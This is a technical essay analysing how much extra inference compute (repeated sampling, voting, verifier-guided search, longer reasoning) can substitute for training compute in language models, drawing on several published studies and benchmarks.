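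The ratio of 11 to 1 holds however many tries the larger model makes. For example, two tries by the larger model both fail with probability 0.64, and the smaller model needs 22 tries to match that. For any two models, the ratio is ln(1 − p of the larger) / ln(1 − p of the smaller), which is close to the ratio of the two values of p when both are small. On a single hard problem, the same-model rate therefore measures how fast the chance of success per try rises with training. The rate is about 1 if ten times the training makes a try ten times as likely to succeed, and about 2 if it makes a try a hundred times as likely.

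The approximation is inaccurate when the larger model is reliable, which is also when sampling is the worst substitute for training. A smaller model with p = 0.02 needs 228 tries to match one try by a larger model with p = 0.99, although the larger model is only about 50 times as likely to succeed on a single try.

The exchange rate is probably worse for long tasks too. *A short comment on AlphaCode* argues that the number of samples required should grow exponentially with program length, though it would take experiments to be sure. Suppose a small model writes each line correctly with probability 0.90 and a larger one with probability 0.95. They get a 20-line program right 12% and 36% of the time, and the small model needs 3.4 tries to match one try by the larger. At 80 lines they succeed 0.02% and 1.7% of the time, and the small model needs 76 tries. The training gap is the same in both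 cases, but the extra inference needed to make up for it rises from 0.53 OOM to 1.88.

### Where the trade stops

Benchmark problems vary widely in difficulty, and a model may have no chance of solving some of them. A small model that averages a 2% success rate per try could have p = 0.02 on every problem, or p = 0.04 on half of them and p = 0 on the rest. The table shows how many tries it needs in each case to match one try by a larger model.

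| Larger model's score with one try | Tries needed if p = 0.02 everywhere | Tries needed if p = 0 on half |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11 | 13 |
| 40% | 25 | 39 |
| 45% | 30 | 56 |
| 49% | 33 | 96 |
| 50% | 34 | No number is enough |
| 60% | 45 | No number is enough |

At 20% the two cases are hard to tell apart. A developer who measured the exchange rate there would expect 45 tries to match a score of 60%, but in the second case no number of tries can raise the score above 50%. To go higher, the developer has to train a model that has some chance of success on the other half.

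Most real sets of problems have no such sharp boundary and include many problems that the model solves very rarely. The chance of failing any one problem shrinks exponentially with the number of tries, but the average across problems shrinks much more slowly, because the problems still unsolved are increasingly the hard ones. If p, the chance of solving a problem in one try, is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share still unsolved after k tries is 1/(k + 1), or about 9% after ten tries and 1% after a hundred. If low values of p are more common, with a density proportional to 1/√p, ten times as many tries cut the unsolved share by a factor of only about three.

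*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for numerical answers, where a guess can be close without being exact. It studies a regression model that makes k guesses and keeps the best one according to a perfect judge. The squared error falls as k^(−2/(1+β)), where β describes how quickly guesses become rarer near the true value. If they don't become rarer, β is 0, and ten times the guesses cut the error by a factor of 100. At β = 1, the factor is 10. In both settings, the value of more sampling depends on how often the trained model already comes close to the right answer.

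### Coverage in practice

Brown and colleagues measured such curves in 2024 on five sets of problems in mathematics, formal proof and programming. They sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem and recorded coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer.

They did not put the observed success rate straight into the pass@k formula, because with a limited number of samples this gives a biased result. If a model drew N samples and C were correct, they calculated the chance that a random choice of k of those N includes a correct one:

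pass@k = 1 − (N − C choose k) / (N choose k)

With 10 samples, 2 of them correct, and k = 5, this gives 78%, while the simple formula with p = 0.2 gives 67%.

Coverage rose steadily on all five sets. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, went from 0.02% with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000 on contest programming problems. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems in words, Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57%. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 82.9% on MATH with 100 samples and 98.44% with 10,000. Its unsolved share therefore fell by a factor of 11 for a hundred times the samples, close to the factor of 10 that the 1/√p spread predicts. (The test used 128 problems, though, and the last figure leaves only two unsolved.)

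For most models and tasks, a formula with two fitted constants described coverage c well:

c = exp(a · k^b)

On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real issues from software projects, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. Fitting the formula to those two points gives a = −1.84 and b = −0.21. It then predicts 27% for five attempts, compared with a measured 29.6%. Five attempts at every issue cost $10.80, while one attempt at each with GPT-4o, then a leading model, cost $39 and solved 24%. The formula fit Llama-3-8B-Instruct's results on formal proofs poorly.

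When Brown and colleagues plotted coverage against the logarithm of the number of samples, models from the same family had S-curves of about the same shape at different horizontal positions. If the shapes match exactly, the horizontal distance between two models' curves is the same at every level of coverage, so a fixed multiple of samples makes up for the difference in training at every level. The formula for a single problem predicts this.

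In AlphaCode's results, by contrast, larger models gained more from each tenfold increase in samples. This is partly compatible with the previous finding, because the S-curve is still getting steeper when coverage is low, and the better model is further along it at any number of samples, so it gains more. But the distance between AlphaCode's 1B and 9B models would have stayed constant if their curves had the same shape, and it grew from 0.92 OOM to more than 1.41. The limit of ten submissions may explain some of this growth, since a model that needs more samples also has to choose its ten from a larger set. Constant rates are therefore a reasonable approximation for related models on tasks where a machine can check every answer, but are less reliable elsewhere.

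*Systems and Methods for Improving Large Language Models with Increased Inference Compute* (Brown, 2025) again reports that coverage often grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of samples over four orders of magnitude. This trend describes the middle of an S-curve, so growth must slow before coverage reaches 100%.

Brown and colleagues also found that all eight Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, solved none of the contest programming problems in 10,000 attempts. They suspect that the models had seen too little code in training. No exchange rate exists for these models at this number of samples, because even one success would require either more training or an unknown number of additional attempts.

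### When the checker accepts wrong answers

High coverage is useful only if there is a way to identify the correct sample. Proof checkers do this without error, but the tests that come with a programming problem often miss mistakes. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that these false positives, wrong answers that pass the tests, limit the accuracy of repeated sampling even with unlimited compute.

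Suppose 2% of a model's samples on some problem are correct, and another 0.5% are wrong but pass the tests. A system that samples until something passes will return a correct answer 2/2.5 = 80% of the time. A hundred tries make it 92% likely that something passes, and a thousand make it virtually certain, but a passing answer is still wrong one time in five. The model therefore can't match a stronger one that is right 90% of the time with a single try, however long it keeps sampling. False negatives, where the tests reject a correct answer, do less harm, since the system can keep sampling until another correct one passes.

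Stroebl and colleagues tested how often this matters on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks for which other researchers had written much more thorough tests. They used the original tests as the checker and the extended ones as the standard of correctness. The weaker a model was with a single try, the more of its passing programs were wrong, and the relationship was close to linear across several model families. Even with unlimited samples, several of the weaker models could not have matched one try by GPT-4o.

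This also casts doubt on coverage figures for programming tasks. Brown and colleagues used the same tests to select programs and to score them, so a task counts as solved even when the tests fail to catch an error in the program. Stroebl and colleagues point out that they would have missed the gap they found if they had done the same. The survey's exchange of three OOMs of training for six of inference therefore assumes a checker that is always or almost always right.

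A wrong answer can also be worse than no answer. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1, each false positive a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8, and each problem on which no program passed a score of 0. Although they ignored the cost of computation, the best number of tries was still finite and often below ten, and for some weak models it was zero. Easy problems tend to yield a passing program early, so the problems left after several tries are the hard ones, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong. If the penalty for a mistake is four times the value of a success, returning an answer is worthwhile only when it is at least 80% likely to be correct.

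Better tests would raise the ceiling. Most of the gap came from a subset of tasks with poor tests, and AlphaCode's developers cut the estimated false-positive rate in their data from 62% to 4%, mainly by adding tests. But they made the new tests by altering existing inputs and keeping those for which 30 known correct solutions gave the same output, and someone with a new problem has no known correct solutions. A language model could write the tests, but Stroebl and colleagues used only tests written by people and leave open how model-written tests would change their results.

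### Choosing without a checker

Many questions have no tests for checking an answer. The simplest alternative is majority voting, which returns the most common answer among the samples. It works only when answers are short enough for several samples to match, so it suits numerical and multiple-choice questions but not essays or programs.

Voting picks the right answer only if that answer appears in the samples more often than any other, so finding it occasionally is not enough. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 40% of samples, one particular wrong answer in 30%, and various other answers in the rest. The right answer wins the vote about 89% of the time with 100 samples and almost always with 1,000. If the two percentages are swapped, voting lowers accuracy from 30% with a single sample to about 11% with 100 and almost zero with 1,000. Once there are enough samples to settle the vote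 on each question, more samples don't change the result.

Brown and colleagues saw this levelling off in Llama-3-8B-Instruct's results on MATH. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage rose by more than 15 percentage points. Over the same range, the largest improvement from either majority voting or a reward model (a model trained to score answers) was from 40.50% to 41.41%, less than one point for a hundredfold increase in inference. The equal-performance curve on the chart of training against inference compute is almost vertical here, so extra sampling replaces almost no training.

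The first few dozen votes can still be valuable. For a language model fine-tuned on carefully cleaned scientific text, Davidson and colleagues estimate a compute-equivalent gain of more than 67 on mathematics benchmarks, and of more than 2,000 when the model also votes over at least 64 samples. Taken at face value, voting multiplied the gain by 30 for 64 times the inference, a rate of 1.2 orders of magnitude of inference per order of magnitude of training. On broader science and engineering benchmarks, voting over at least 16 samples raised the gain only from about 5 to more than 6. Most of these figures are lower bounds, so the comparison is rough, but the value of voting clearly varies a lot between tasks.

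Using a language model as the judge creates another form of the false-positive problem. Halder and Pehlevan's regression model includes a judge whose ratings can differ from the truth. If the difference is small, error keeps falling as the number of samples grows, but if it is large, error starts to rise beyond some optimal number. This happens because a larger set of samples is more likely to contain an answer that the judge rates highly for the wrong reason.

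Sometimes picking an answer other than the one the judge scores highest can help. In the model, a setting called temperature controls how often this happens, and for a given number of samples some intermediate temperature may do best. Halder and Pehlevan also found that intermediate temperatures worked best in tests on school mathematics problems, where the models answering included Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the judges included Mistral-7B-Instruct. They also describe a 2025 method by Di and colleagues in which the judge chooses only among answers that occur often, so that one odd answer with a high score cannot win. In Halder and Pehlevan's regression model, the advantage of extra inference over extra training shrinks as the task becomes harder.

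The agent results of Suvarna and colleagues suggest how much extra compute poor selection requires. With 32 attempts instead of one, Tmax-9B's score rose from 31.5% to 61.8% when a perfect checker chose the answer, but only to about 45% when the model chose for itself. If coverage grew in proportion to the logarithm of the number of attempts, a perfect checker would have reached 45% with between four and five attempts. Relying on the model's own judgement therefore took about seven times as much compute for the same improvement, and multiplied the exchange rate by 2.3.

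## When does a small model with search beat a larger model at equal total compute?

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model and have it answer each question once, or train a smaller model and use the remaining compute for search. A FLOP-matched comparison gives both options the same total of training and inference compute. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known comparison of this kind in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, using Google's PaLM 2-S\* language model and 500 competition problems from the MATH benchmark. The small model had no answer key, so it had to choose among its own answers.

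### Searching and revising

Snell and colleagues tried two ways of spending extra inference. One was to search with a process reward model, which estimates after each step of a solution how likely it is to reach the right answer. To train it, they had PaLM 2-S\* write 16 solutions to each training problem and then finish each solution 16 times from every step. The target score for a step was the share of those finishes that were correct. They had first tried a public dataset in which people judged solution steps written by GPT-4, but wrong solutions could easily score high with the resulting reward model.

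They compared three search methods:

- Best-of-N writes N complete solutions, adds up the scores of those that share a final answer, and returns the answer with the highest total.
- Beam search works step by step. With N = 16 and a width of 4, the model writes 16 first steps, keeps the best four, writes four continuations of each, and repeats for up to 40 rounds.
- Lookahead search also writes k further steps before it scores a step, which makes it k + 1 times as expensive.

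Beam search beat best-of-N at small compute budgets but often did worse at large ones, where it found solutions that the reward model scored too highly. Some of these ended in repetitive filler, and others were only one or two steps long. Lookahead search, the most powerful of the three methods, generally did worst for the same amount of compute.

The other approach was to have the model revise its answers in sequence. PaLM 2-S\* could not do this well when only prompted, so Snell and colleagues fine-tuned it on chains of up to four wrong answers followed by a correct one. They picked the last wrong answer to resemble the correct one, so the model would learn to repair a mistake instead of starting over. Accuracy rose with each revision, even beyond the fourth. But the model also turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones, so they needed a separate verifier or a vote to choose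 the best answer from the chain.

### Choosing a method by difficulty

Snell and colleagues drew 2,048 samples per question and sorted the questions into five equal bins by how often PaLM 2-S\* was right. Beam search got worse as its budget grew on the two easiest bins, but it consistently beat best-of-N on the third and fourth. No method made much progress on the hardest bin. A single long chain of revisions worked best on easy questions, while harder ones needed several chains in parallel, probably because the first attempt had often taken the wrong approach.

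They then used half of the questions to choose the best method for each bin and tested those choices on the other half. With search, this approach nearly matched best-of-64 using only 16 samples. With revisions, it beat 256 parallel samples using only 64. A fourfold saving is 0.6 OOMs of inference. If the model replaces 14 times as much training compute (1.15 OOMs), this saving lowers the exchange rate by about 0.5 OOMs of inference per OOM of training.

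### How much inference the small model may use

The comparison with a larger model depends on the inference load, R, which is the number of tokens a model will generate over its lifetime divided by the number it was trained on. Let the small model have N parameters, let D be its training tokens, and let it generate RD tokens if it answers every question once. The matching rule then takes four steps:

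1. Training the small model and answering once takes 6ND + 2NRD FLOP.
2. A model M times larger, trained on the same data, takes M times as much for both, or M(6ND + 2NRD).
3. If the small model uses k times as much inference, its total is 6ND + 2NkRD.
4. Setting the last two totals equal and solving for k gives

k = M + 3(M − 1)/R

The M term reflects that the small model uses 1/M as much compute per token as the larger one. The other term is the training compute saved per token generated. It shrinks as the small model generates more tokens, so a heavily used model can use little more than M times its ordinary inference compute.

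Snell and colleagues compared PaLM 2-S\* with a model about 14 times larger at three inference loads. If a model is trained on 200 billion tokens and writes 1,000 tokens per answer, these loads correspond to 32 million, 158 million and 4.4 billion answers.

| Load R | Inference allowed per question, k | Break-even rate, same-model count | Break-even rate, larger-model count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258× | 2.10 | 1.10 |
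| 0.79 | 63× | 1.57 | 0.57 |
| 22 | 16× | 1.05 | 0.05 |

The break-even exchange rate is the small model's extra inference divided by the training it must replace, both in OOMs. At R = 0.16, the small model has 2.41 OOMs of extra inference to replace 1.15 OOMs of training, so it wins if the true same-model rate is below 2.10. At Villalobos and Atkinson's rate of 1.45 for sampling with resource-intensive checking, the small model would win only up to a load of about 1.2.

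### Which questions favor the small model

Which model did better depended on question difficulty as well as load. The small model generally did better on the three easiest difficulty bins, sometimes on the fourth, and more often at low loads. The larger model usually did better on the two hardest bins or at high load. With revisions, however, the small model kept its lead on easy questions even as the load rose.

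The exchange rate therefore varies with difficulty across most of the range in the table. The same-model rate at which inference replaces training is below 1.05 where the small model wins at R = 22, and above 2.10 where the larger model wins even at R = 0.16. In the hardest bin, the small model almost never produces a right answer, so even 258 times the inference helps it little.

The often-quoted result that a small model can outperform one 14 times larger therefore holds only for some questions and some inference loads. Snell and colleagues restrict it to problems on which the small model already has some success. The factor of 14 comes from the larger model they chose for comparison, so it does not measure the largest size gap that search can close.

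Binning the questions by the small model's own success rate probably favors it slightly on the easy ones. The easy bins collect the questions that suit it best, including some that the larger model may do relatively poorly on. Binning by the larger model's success rate would create the opposite bias.

### What the comparison leaves out

The larger model answered only once, taking the most probable token at each step. If it gave s answers to each question, the small model's allowance would become

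k = Ms + 3(M − 1)/R

At R = 0.16, letting the larger model give four answers raises its total compute by only 15%, because most of that total is training. Its inference compute rises by 0.6 OOM, while the small model's allowance rises by only 0.07 OOM, from 258 to 300. At R = 22, four answers would multiply the larger model's total by 3.6. Limiting the larger model to one answer is therefore a serious handicap at low load, where the small model does best.

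The budget also leaves out the verifier's compute, since it counts only the answers that the small model generates. Snell and colleagues built their verifiers from the same small model, PaLM 2-S\*, so the verifier uses about as much compute to read a token as the small model uses to write one. Counting both would halve the allowances to about 129, 32 and 8 samples.

Estimating difficulty takes even more compute. It requires 2,048 samples per question, which is eight times the largest budget in the table and about 130 times the smallest, and Snell and colleagues don't count these samples, for simplicity. The bins in the matched comparison also rely on knowing the correct answers. Sorting questions by the verifier's scores instead still took 2,048 samples per question and gave similar results, although search lost some of its advantage at large budgets.

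Later work suggests that an estimate that takes much less compute can be good enough. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a small classifier to decide whether a question should get 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 samples before a majority vote, using features such as the question's length and how many numbers it contains. On 200 MATH questions with an average budget of three samples, DeepSeek-V3 scored 53.4% when the samples were allocated at random, 57.5% with the classifier and 58.6% with an ideal allocation. The classifier captured about four fifths of the possible gain over random allocation.

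Zhai and colleagues put the compute for running the classifier at under 1% of inference, but first they had to collect 48 answers to every question and compare them with the answer key. One of the classifier's features also comes from a call to a language model, which would add noticeably to the compute for three samples unless the call is very short. The classifier chooses only the number of samples, so it has not been shown to choose between search and revisions.

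Snell and colleagues also held the training data fixed, so all of the larger model's extra training compute went into its size. Under compute-optimal training, 14 times the compute would train a model only 3.7 times larger, on 3.7 times the data. Each of its tokens would take 3.7 times as much inference compute as one of the small model's, and the allowance would become 3.7 + 39/R. That hardly changes the allowance at R = 0.16, where it is still about 248 times the small model's ordinary inference compute, but at R = 22 the allowance falls from 16 times to 5.5. The better-balanced model would probably also be more accurate than the one scaled only in size, unless the small model had already been trained on far more data than is compute-optimal for its size.

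Finally, the small model had training that the larger one lacked. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned it to revise its answers and trained verifiers on 12,000 MATH problems. This added little to the total compute, but some of the improvement that the comparison attributes to inference may come from practice on MATH problems.

### When both models search

*Inference Scaling Laws* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compared the 7-billion- and 34-billion-parameter versions of Llemma, a language model for mathematics, using search with both. It matched only inference compute, so the comparison left out the extra compute used to train the larger model.

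Their search method, REBASE, divides a budget of continuations among partial solutions in proportion to exp(score/0.1), where the score comes from a process reward model. With 32 continuations and two partial solutions that score 0.9 and 0.8, the better one gets 23 and the other gets 9. Lower-scoring partial solutions still get some continuations. Unlike some tree searches, REBASE does not have to finish a solution to judge it. On MATH, the 7B model scored 46.8% with 32 REBASE samples and 45.5% with 256 ordinary samples, which used almost seven times as much compute.

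The table compares the two models at similar budgets, with the 34B model using about 20% more compute in each row.

| Test and method | 7B model, 32 samples | 34B model, 8 samples |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, majority vote | 41.0% | 39.9% |
| MATH, REBASE with weighted vote | 46.8% | 42.9% |
| GSM8K, majority vote | 80.0% | 84.3% |
| GSM8K, REBASE with weighted vote | 87.3% | 86.9% |

The small model beats the larger one in both REBASE rows. But the FLOP counts appear to omit the 34-billion-parameter reward model that guides REBASE, since Wu and colleagues list the same FLOP for votes that use the reward model and votes that do not. If the reward model reads every token once, it adds almost five times the compute used for generation with the 7B model, but only an amount equal to generation with the 34B model. The REBASE runs on MATH would then take about 8.7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per question for the 7B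 model and 3.5 × 10¹⁴ for the 34B model.

With 32 samples, the 34B model scored 49.2% on MATH. Interpolating between its two scores suggests it would reach about 47% with the 7B model's corrected budget, roughly the same score as the 7B model. It is also doubtful that using the 7B model reduces training compute, because anyone who wants to run this system must first train a 34B model as the judge.

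Majority voting needs no judge, so those rows are the cleaner test. There the small model leads by one point on MATH, too little to mean much on 500 questions, and trails by four points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When both models use search and equal inference compute, the small model's only clear advantage is that it takes less compute to train.

Wu and colleagues also tested Pythia models of several sizes on GSM8K. Small models did best at low inference budgets, until their accuracy levelled off and larger ones overtook them. The fitted relationship between the inference budget C, in FLOP, and the best model size N is

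log₁₀ C = 1.19 · log₁₀ N + 2.03

With ten times the inference budget, the best choice is therefore a model 6.9 times larger, which leaves enough compute for only about 1.4 times as many tokens. Someone who already has models of every size should use most of an increase in inference compute to run a larger model.

### One billion parameters against 405 billion

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compares models much further apart in size. On the same 500 MATH questions, Llama-3.2-1B scored 72.2% with a search budget of 512, and Llama-3.1-405B scored 71.4% with a single answer per question, a difference of four questions. Some of the small model's answers lacked the expected formatting, so Liu and colleagues used a 32-billion-parameter model to extract them. On AIME 2024, a harder contest with 30 problems, the 1B model solved three and the 405B model solved seven.

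The 3B model is stronger evidence. It scored 75.6% on MATH and solved nine of the AIME problems, beating the 405B model on both. Liu and colleagues put its training compute at 1.62 × 10²³ FLOP, against 3.65 × 10²⁵ for the larger model, and its inference compute at 3.07 × 10¹⁷, against 4.25 × 10¹⁷. Its total compute is 225 times smaller, but this is just the ratio of training compute, because the inference covers only the test questions. That inference is about a hundred-millionth of the larger model's training compute, a far smaller load than any Snell and colleagues considered.

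The description of these totals does not mention the verifier, and Liu and colleagues used verifiers with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. A 7B verifier that read everything the 3B model wrote would raise inference compute to 2.4 times that of the 405B model. A 72B verifier would raise it to 18 times. The small model would still use less compute overall for a few hundred questions, but a popular service could answer enough questions to eliminate that advantage.

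Another of Liu and colleagues' comparisons has a bigger problem. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with search, scored 83.3% on AIME 2024, against 79.8% for DeepSeek-R1, and they calculate that it used 79 times less total compute. But the 7B model was trained on 800,000 examples written by R1, so it could not exist without R1. The calculation also counts all 671 billion of R1's parameters, although R1 uses only about 37 billion per token. With the smaller number, R1's training compute is only about 4 times the 7B model's, and the 7B model uses 3.7 times as much inference compute as R1.

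Liu and colleagues did give search to larger models in a separate test. These are the results on MATH for the Qwen2.5 family:

| Parameters | One answer | Majority vote | Search with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 31.6% | 47.2% | 76.4% |
| 1.5B | 54.4% | 68.4% | 85.6% |
| 3B | 64.0% | 77.0% | 87.6% |
| 7B | 76.8% | 83.6% | 91.0% |
| 14B | 80.2% | 85.6% | 91.0% |
| 32B | 82.4% | 87.0% | 90.6% |
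| 72B | 83.8% | 87.2% | 91.8% |

The 0.5B model with search scores nearly as well as a single answer from the 7B model, which is 14 times larger. Snell and colleagues found a similar result. The 7B model with search beats a single answer from the 72B model by seven points, but when both use search, the 72B model leads by 0.8 points. With search, models from 7B upwards score so closely that the test can hardly be used to rank them, partly because few questions remain unsolved.

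Here too, much of the result depends on the verifier. The 7B model scores 91.0% with a 72B verifier and 88.0% with a 7B verifier. The second score is well above that of a single answer from the 72B model, but only 0.8 points above that model's majority vote, which needs no verifier. So a small model with a small verifier can replace a model ten times its size on these questions if the larger model doesn't use much extra inference.

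Liu and colleagues agree with Snell and colleagues that the best method depends on problem difficulty. For models below 7B, best-of-N worked better on easy problems and beam search on harder ones. But for the 72B model, best-of-N was best at every difficulty level. Results also depended on the verifier. With some verifiers, search did worse than majority voting, and at the same nominal budget, the same model could generate almost twice as many tokens with one verifier as with another.

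### The same strategies on newer models

*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) bears on how much of this carries over to models that already reason at length. It tested eight open models, six of them reasoning models, on AIME problems and the GPQA Diamond science questions. It applied the same strategies to every model, none of which used a verifier: majority voting, voting among only the shortest or only the longest answers, and a beam search that kept the continuations the model itself found most probable. It measured compute in tokens and did not compare small models with large ones at equal compute.

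Wider beam searches helped no group of models and made several worse. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell sharply once the beam was wider than two. With plenty of compute, majority voting over many samples worked best for every group, on both easy and hard problems. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the best strategy does not depend on difficulty, which seems to contradict Snell and colleagues.

The two studies offered their models different choices, however. Snell and colleagues found that the better choice between search guided by a reward model and simple sampling, or between revising and starting again, depends on a problem's difficulty. Agarwal and colleagues used neither a reward model nor revisions, but in their data difficulty still affected whether long or short answers were more accurate. On hard problems, Qwen3-32B was right in 45% of its long answers and 22% of its short ones, while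 on easy problems it was right in 63% of its long answers and 75% of its short ones. The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to, but together they show that choosing a method by difficulty is not a general rule.

They also compare R1 with R1-32B, a smaller model distilled from it, using eight votes each. R1 scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, while R1-32B scored 64.6%, and R1 also led on all three AIME sets. R1 still led on all four benchmarks when it stopped early and used only the first answers to finish, so eight votes did not make up for the difference in training.

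### Letting the training data vary

Two studies from 2026 drop the assumption that both models see the same data. Roberts and colleagues trained 21 small models on far more data than is compute-optimal. They then compared models with equal training compute and equal inference compute, so a smaller model got both more data and more samples.

The smaller models did better on all eight tasks. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, a model with 37 million parameters solved 49.9% and one with 455 million solved 27.3%. Both were trained with 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. By the 6ND formula, that is about 115 billion tokens for the small model and about 9 billion for the larger one. The larger model's 21 tokens per parameter is close to the compute-optimal ratio. The inference budget allowed about 27 samples from the small model and about two from the larger one. The smaller models still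 did better after fine-tuning on a task, though with one form of fine-tuning the gap on SciQ, a set of science questions, was fairly narrow, at 66.8% to 57.6%.

LAMBADA is the fairest of the eight comparisons. In five of the others, the larger model had 901 million parameters but was trained on only about five tokens per parameter, and its inference budget covered roughly one sample. All eight use pass@k, which assumes a perfect checker. The experiment shows that extra training data can make a small model better suited to repeated sampling, but it shows this only for models below a billion parameters on simple tasks.

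*FLOP-Efficient Training* (2026) instead stops training early. A Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, taken a little over halfway through its training, solved 8.84% of the HumanEval programming tasks within eight attempts. The fully trained 6.9B model solved 6.8% with one attempt. The small model used 4.4 times less training compute but about 3.2 times as much inference compute per task, so with answers of equal length it would use less compute overall up to a load of about 1. But the fully trained 2.8B model solved 6.7% with a single attempt, so the larger model's extra parameters improved its score very little on this test, and the extra attempts had almost no advantage from size to make up for.

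## How much training is a reasoning model's longer thinking worth?

A reasoning model uses its extra inference compute to write one long chain of thought before it replies, which can run to tens of thousands of tokens. Reinforcement learning trains the model to do this productively, so its advantage over an ordinary model comes from both extra training and extra inference. To find an exchange rate, we have to separate the two.

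### How reinforcement learning makes long answers useful

Reinforcement learning for reasoning relies mainly on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several answers to a problem, the program scores them, and training makes the tokens in the better answers more likely. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a common version, GRPO, which weights each answer by its score minus the average score for that problem, divided by the standard deviation of those scores. If 4 of 16 answers are correct and a correct answer scores 1, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

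This scoring can favor longer answers without rewarding length itself, because answers that check their own steps and start again after a mistake use more tokens and are more often correct. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced the first reasoning model, o1, reports that o1 learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and change its approach when one failed. With one answer per problem, o1 solved 74% of the 2024 AIME contest, against 12% for GPT-4o. A model does not need examples of such reasoning to start learning it. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports that the model of that name started reinforcement learning without having seen any reasoning traces and kept improving over thousands of training steps.

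Training models to reason took little compute at first. Khatri and colleagues put the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, at 3.75% of the compute used for its pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. Most of the extra compute for early reasoning models therefore went to inference.

### A tenfold gain, with no charge for the longer answers

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated the compute-equivalent gain from reasoning in three steps:

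1. Take a family of ordinary models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and fit an S-curve that relates their benchmark scores to their pretraining compute.
2. Read off the curve how much pretraining compute an ordinary model would need to match the reasoning model's score.
3. Divide by the compute used to train the ordinary model that the reasoning model probably started from.

The gain was about 9 for o1 at high effort compared with GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond. The estimates for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models ranged from 1 to 100 across GPQA, the hardest MATH problems and a mock AIME, with a central value of about 10.

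The estimate does not account for the extra inference compute that longer answers use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, writes two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even with extended thinking turned off. Turning extended thinking on multiplies the number of tokens by another 10 to 20.

Epoch AI suggests that Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking already had about half of the gain on a logarithmic scale. If the total gain is a factor of 10, training and thinking each contribute a factor of about 3.2. Extended thinking then uses 10 to 20 times the inference to replace 3.2 times the training, a same-model rate of 2.0 to 2.6. Comparing the full tenfold gain with the full 20- to 60-fold increase in tokens gives a rate of 1.3 to 1.8, but this attributes to inference some of the gain that came from reinforcement learning.

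These figures are uncertain, partly because outsiders must guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from. Epoch AI treats Claude 3.7 Sonnet as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added reasoning training, and o3 as a descendant of GPT-4o, though o3 may have come from GPT-4.1. The curve is also fitted to few models, and the later ones had better training methods as well as more compute. The fit treats all of their improvement as the result of compute, so it overstates the effect of extra compute and understates the gain from reasoning.

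The gain also varies by task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's largest thinking budget was worth four times as much training compute on the mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. On about a tenth of the benchmarks for which Epoch AI had paired scores, reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones.

### Gains at equal length and gains from length

Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* used the same data to separate the two effects more carefully. He plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores at several thinking budgets against the logarithm of its output tokens and drew a line through them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell slightly below this line. Its vertical distance to the line is the gain from reinforcement learning at equal output length, and the rise in score along the line from there is the gain from longer answers.

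| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH, the longest answers had about 30 times as many tokens, so each tenfold increase in tokens added about 19 points. At that rate, matching the 6 points that reinforcement learning added at equal length would take about twice as many tokens. On GPQA Diamond, matching the 9 points it added would take at least four times as many.

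Ord attributes more of the improvement to inference than Epoch AI, which splits it evenly, mainly because he counts the extra tokens that Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes even with extended thinking off. Epoch AI credited the model's whole improvement in that mode to training. Ord also divides percentage points, whereas Epoch AI divides orders of magnitude of compute.

The mock AIME share is the least certain, because the base model scored close to zero, where a straight line fits badly. Ord also tried S-curves and still found that most of the gain came from longer answers. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had improvements besides reasoning training, the part due to reinforcement learning would be even smaller. But all three results come from one pair of models.

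The division also hides an interaction between the training and the tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet might have gained little from writing 30 times as much, in which case the 28 points on MATH required both. Separating their effects requires varying each independently. *The Price of Reasoning* (2026) did this for translation by training models with and without thinking, then testing both kinds with and without it. Thinking during inference improved translations whether or not the model had been trained with thinking, and training with thinking added only a little. Translation may be a special case, though, because a model can usually produce a decent translation without working anything out first.

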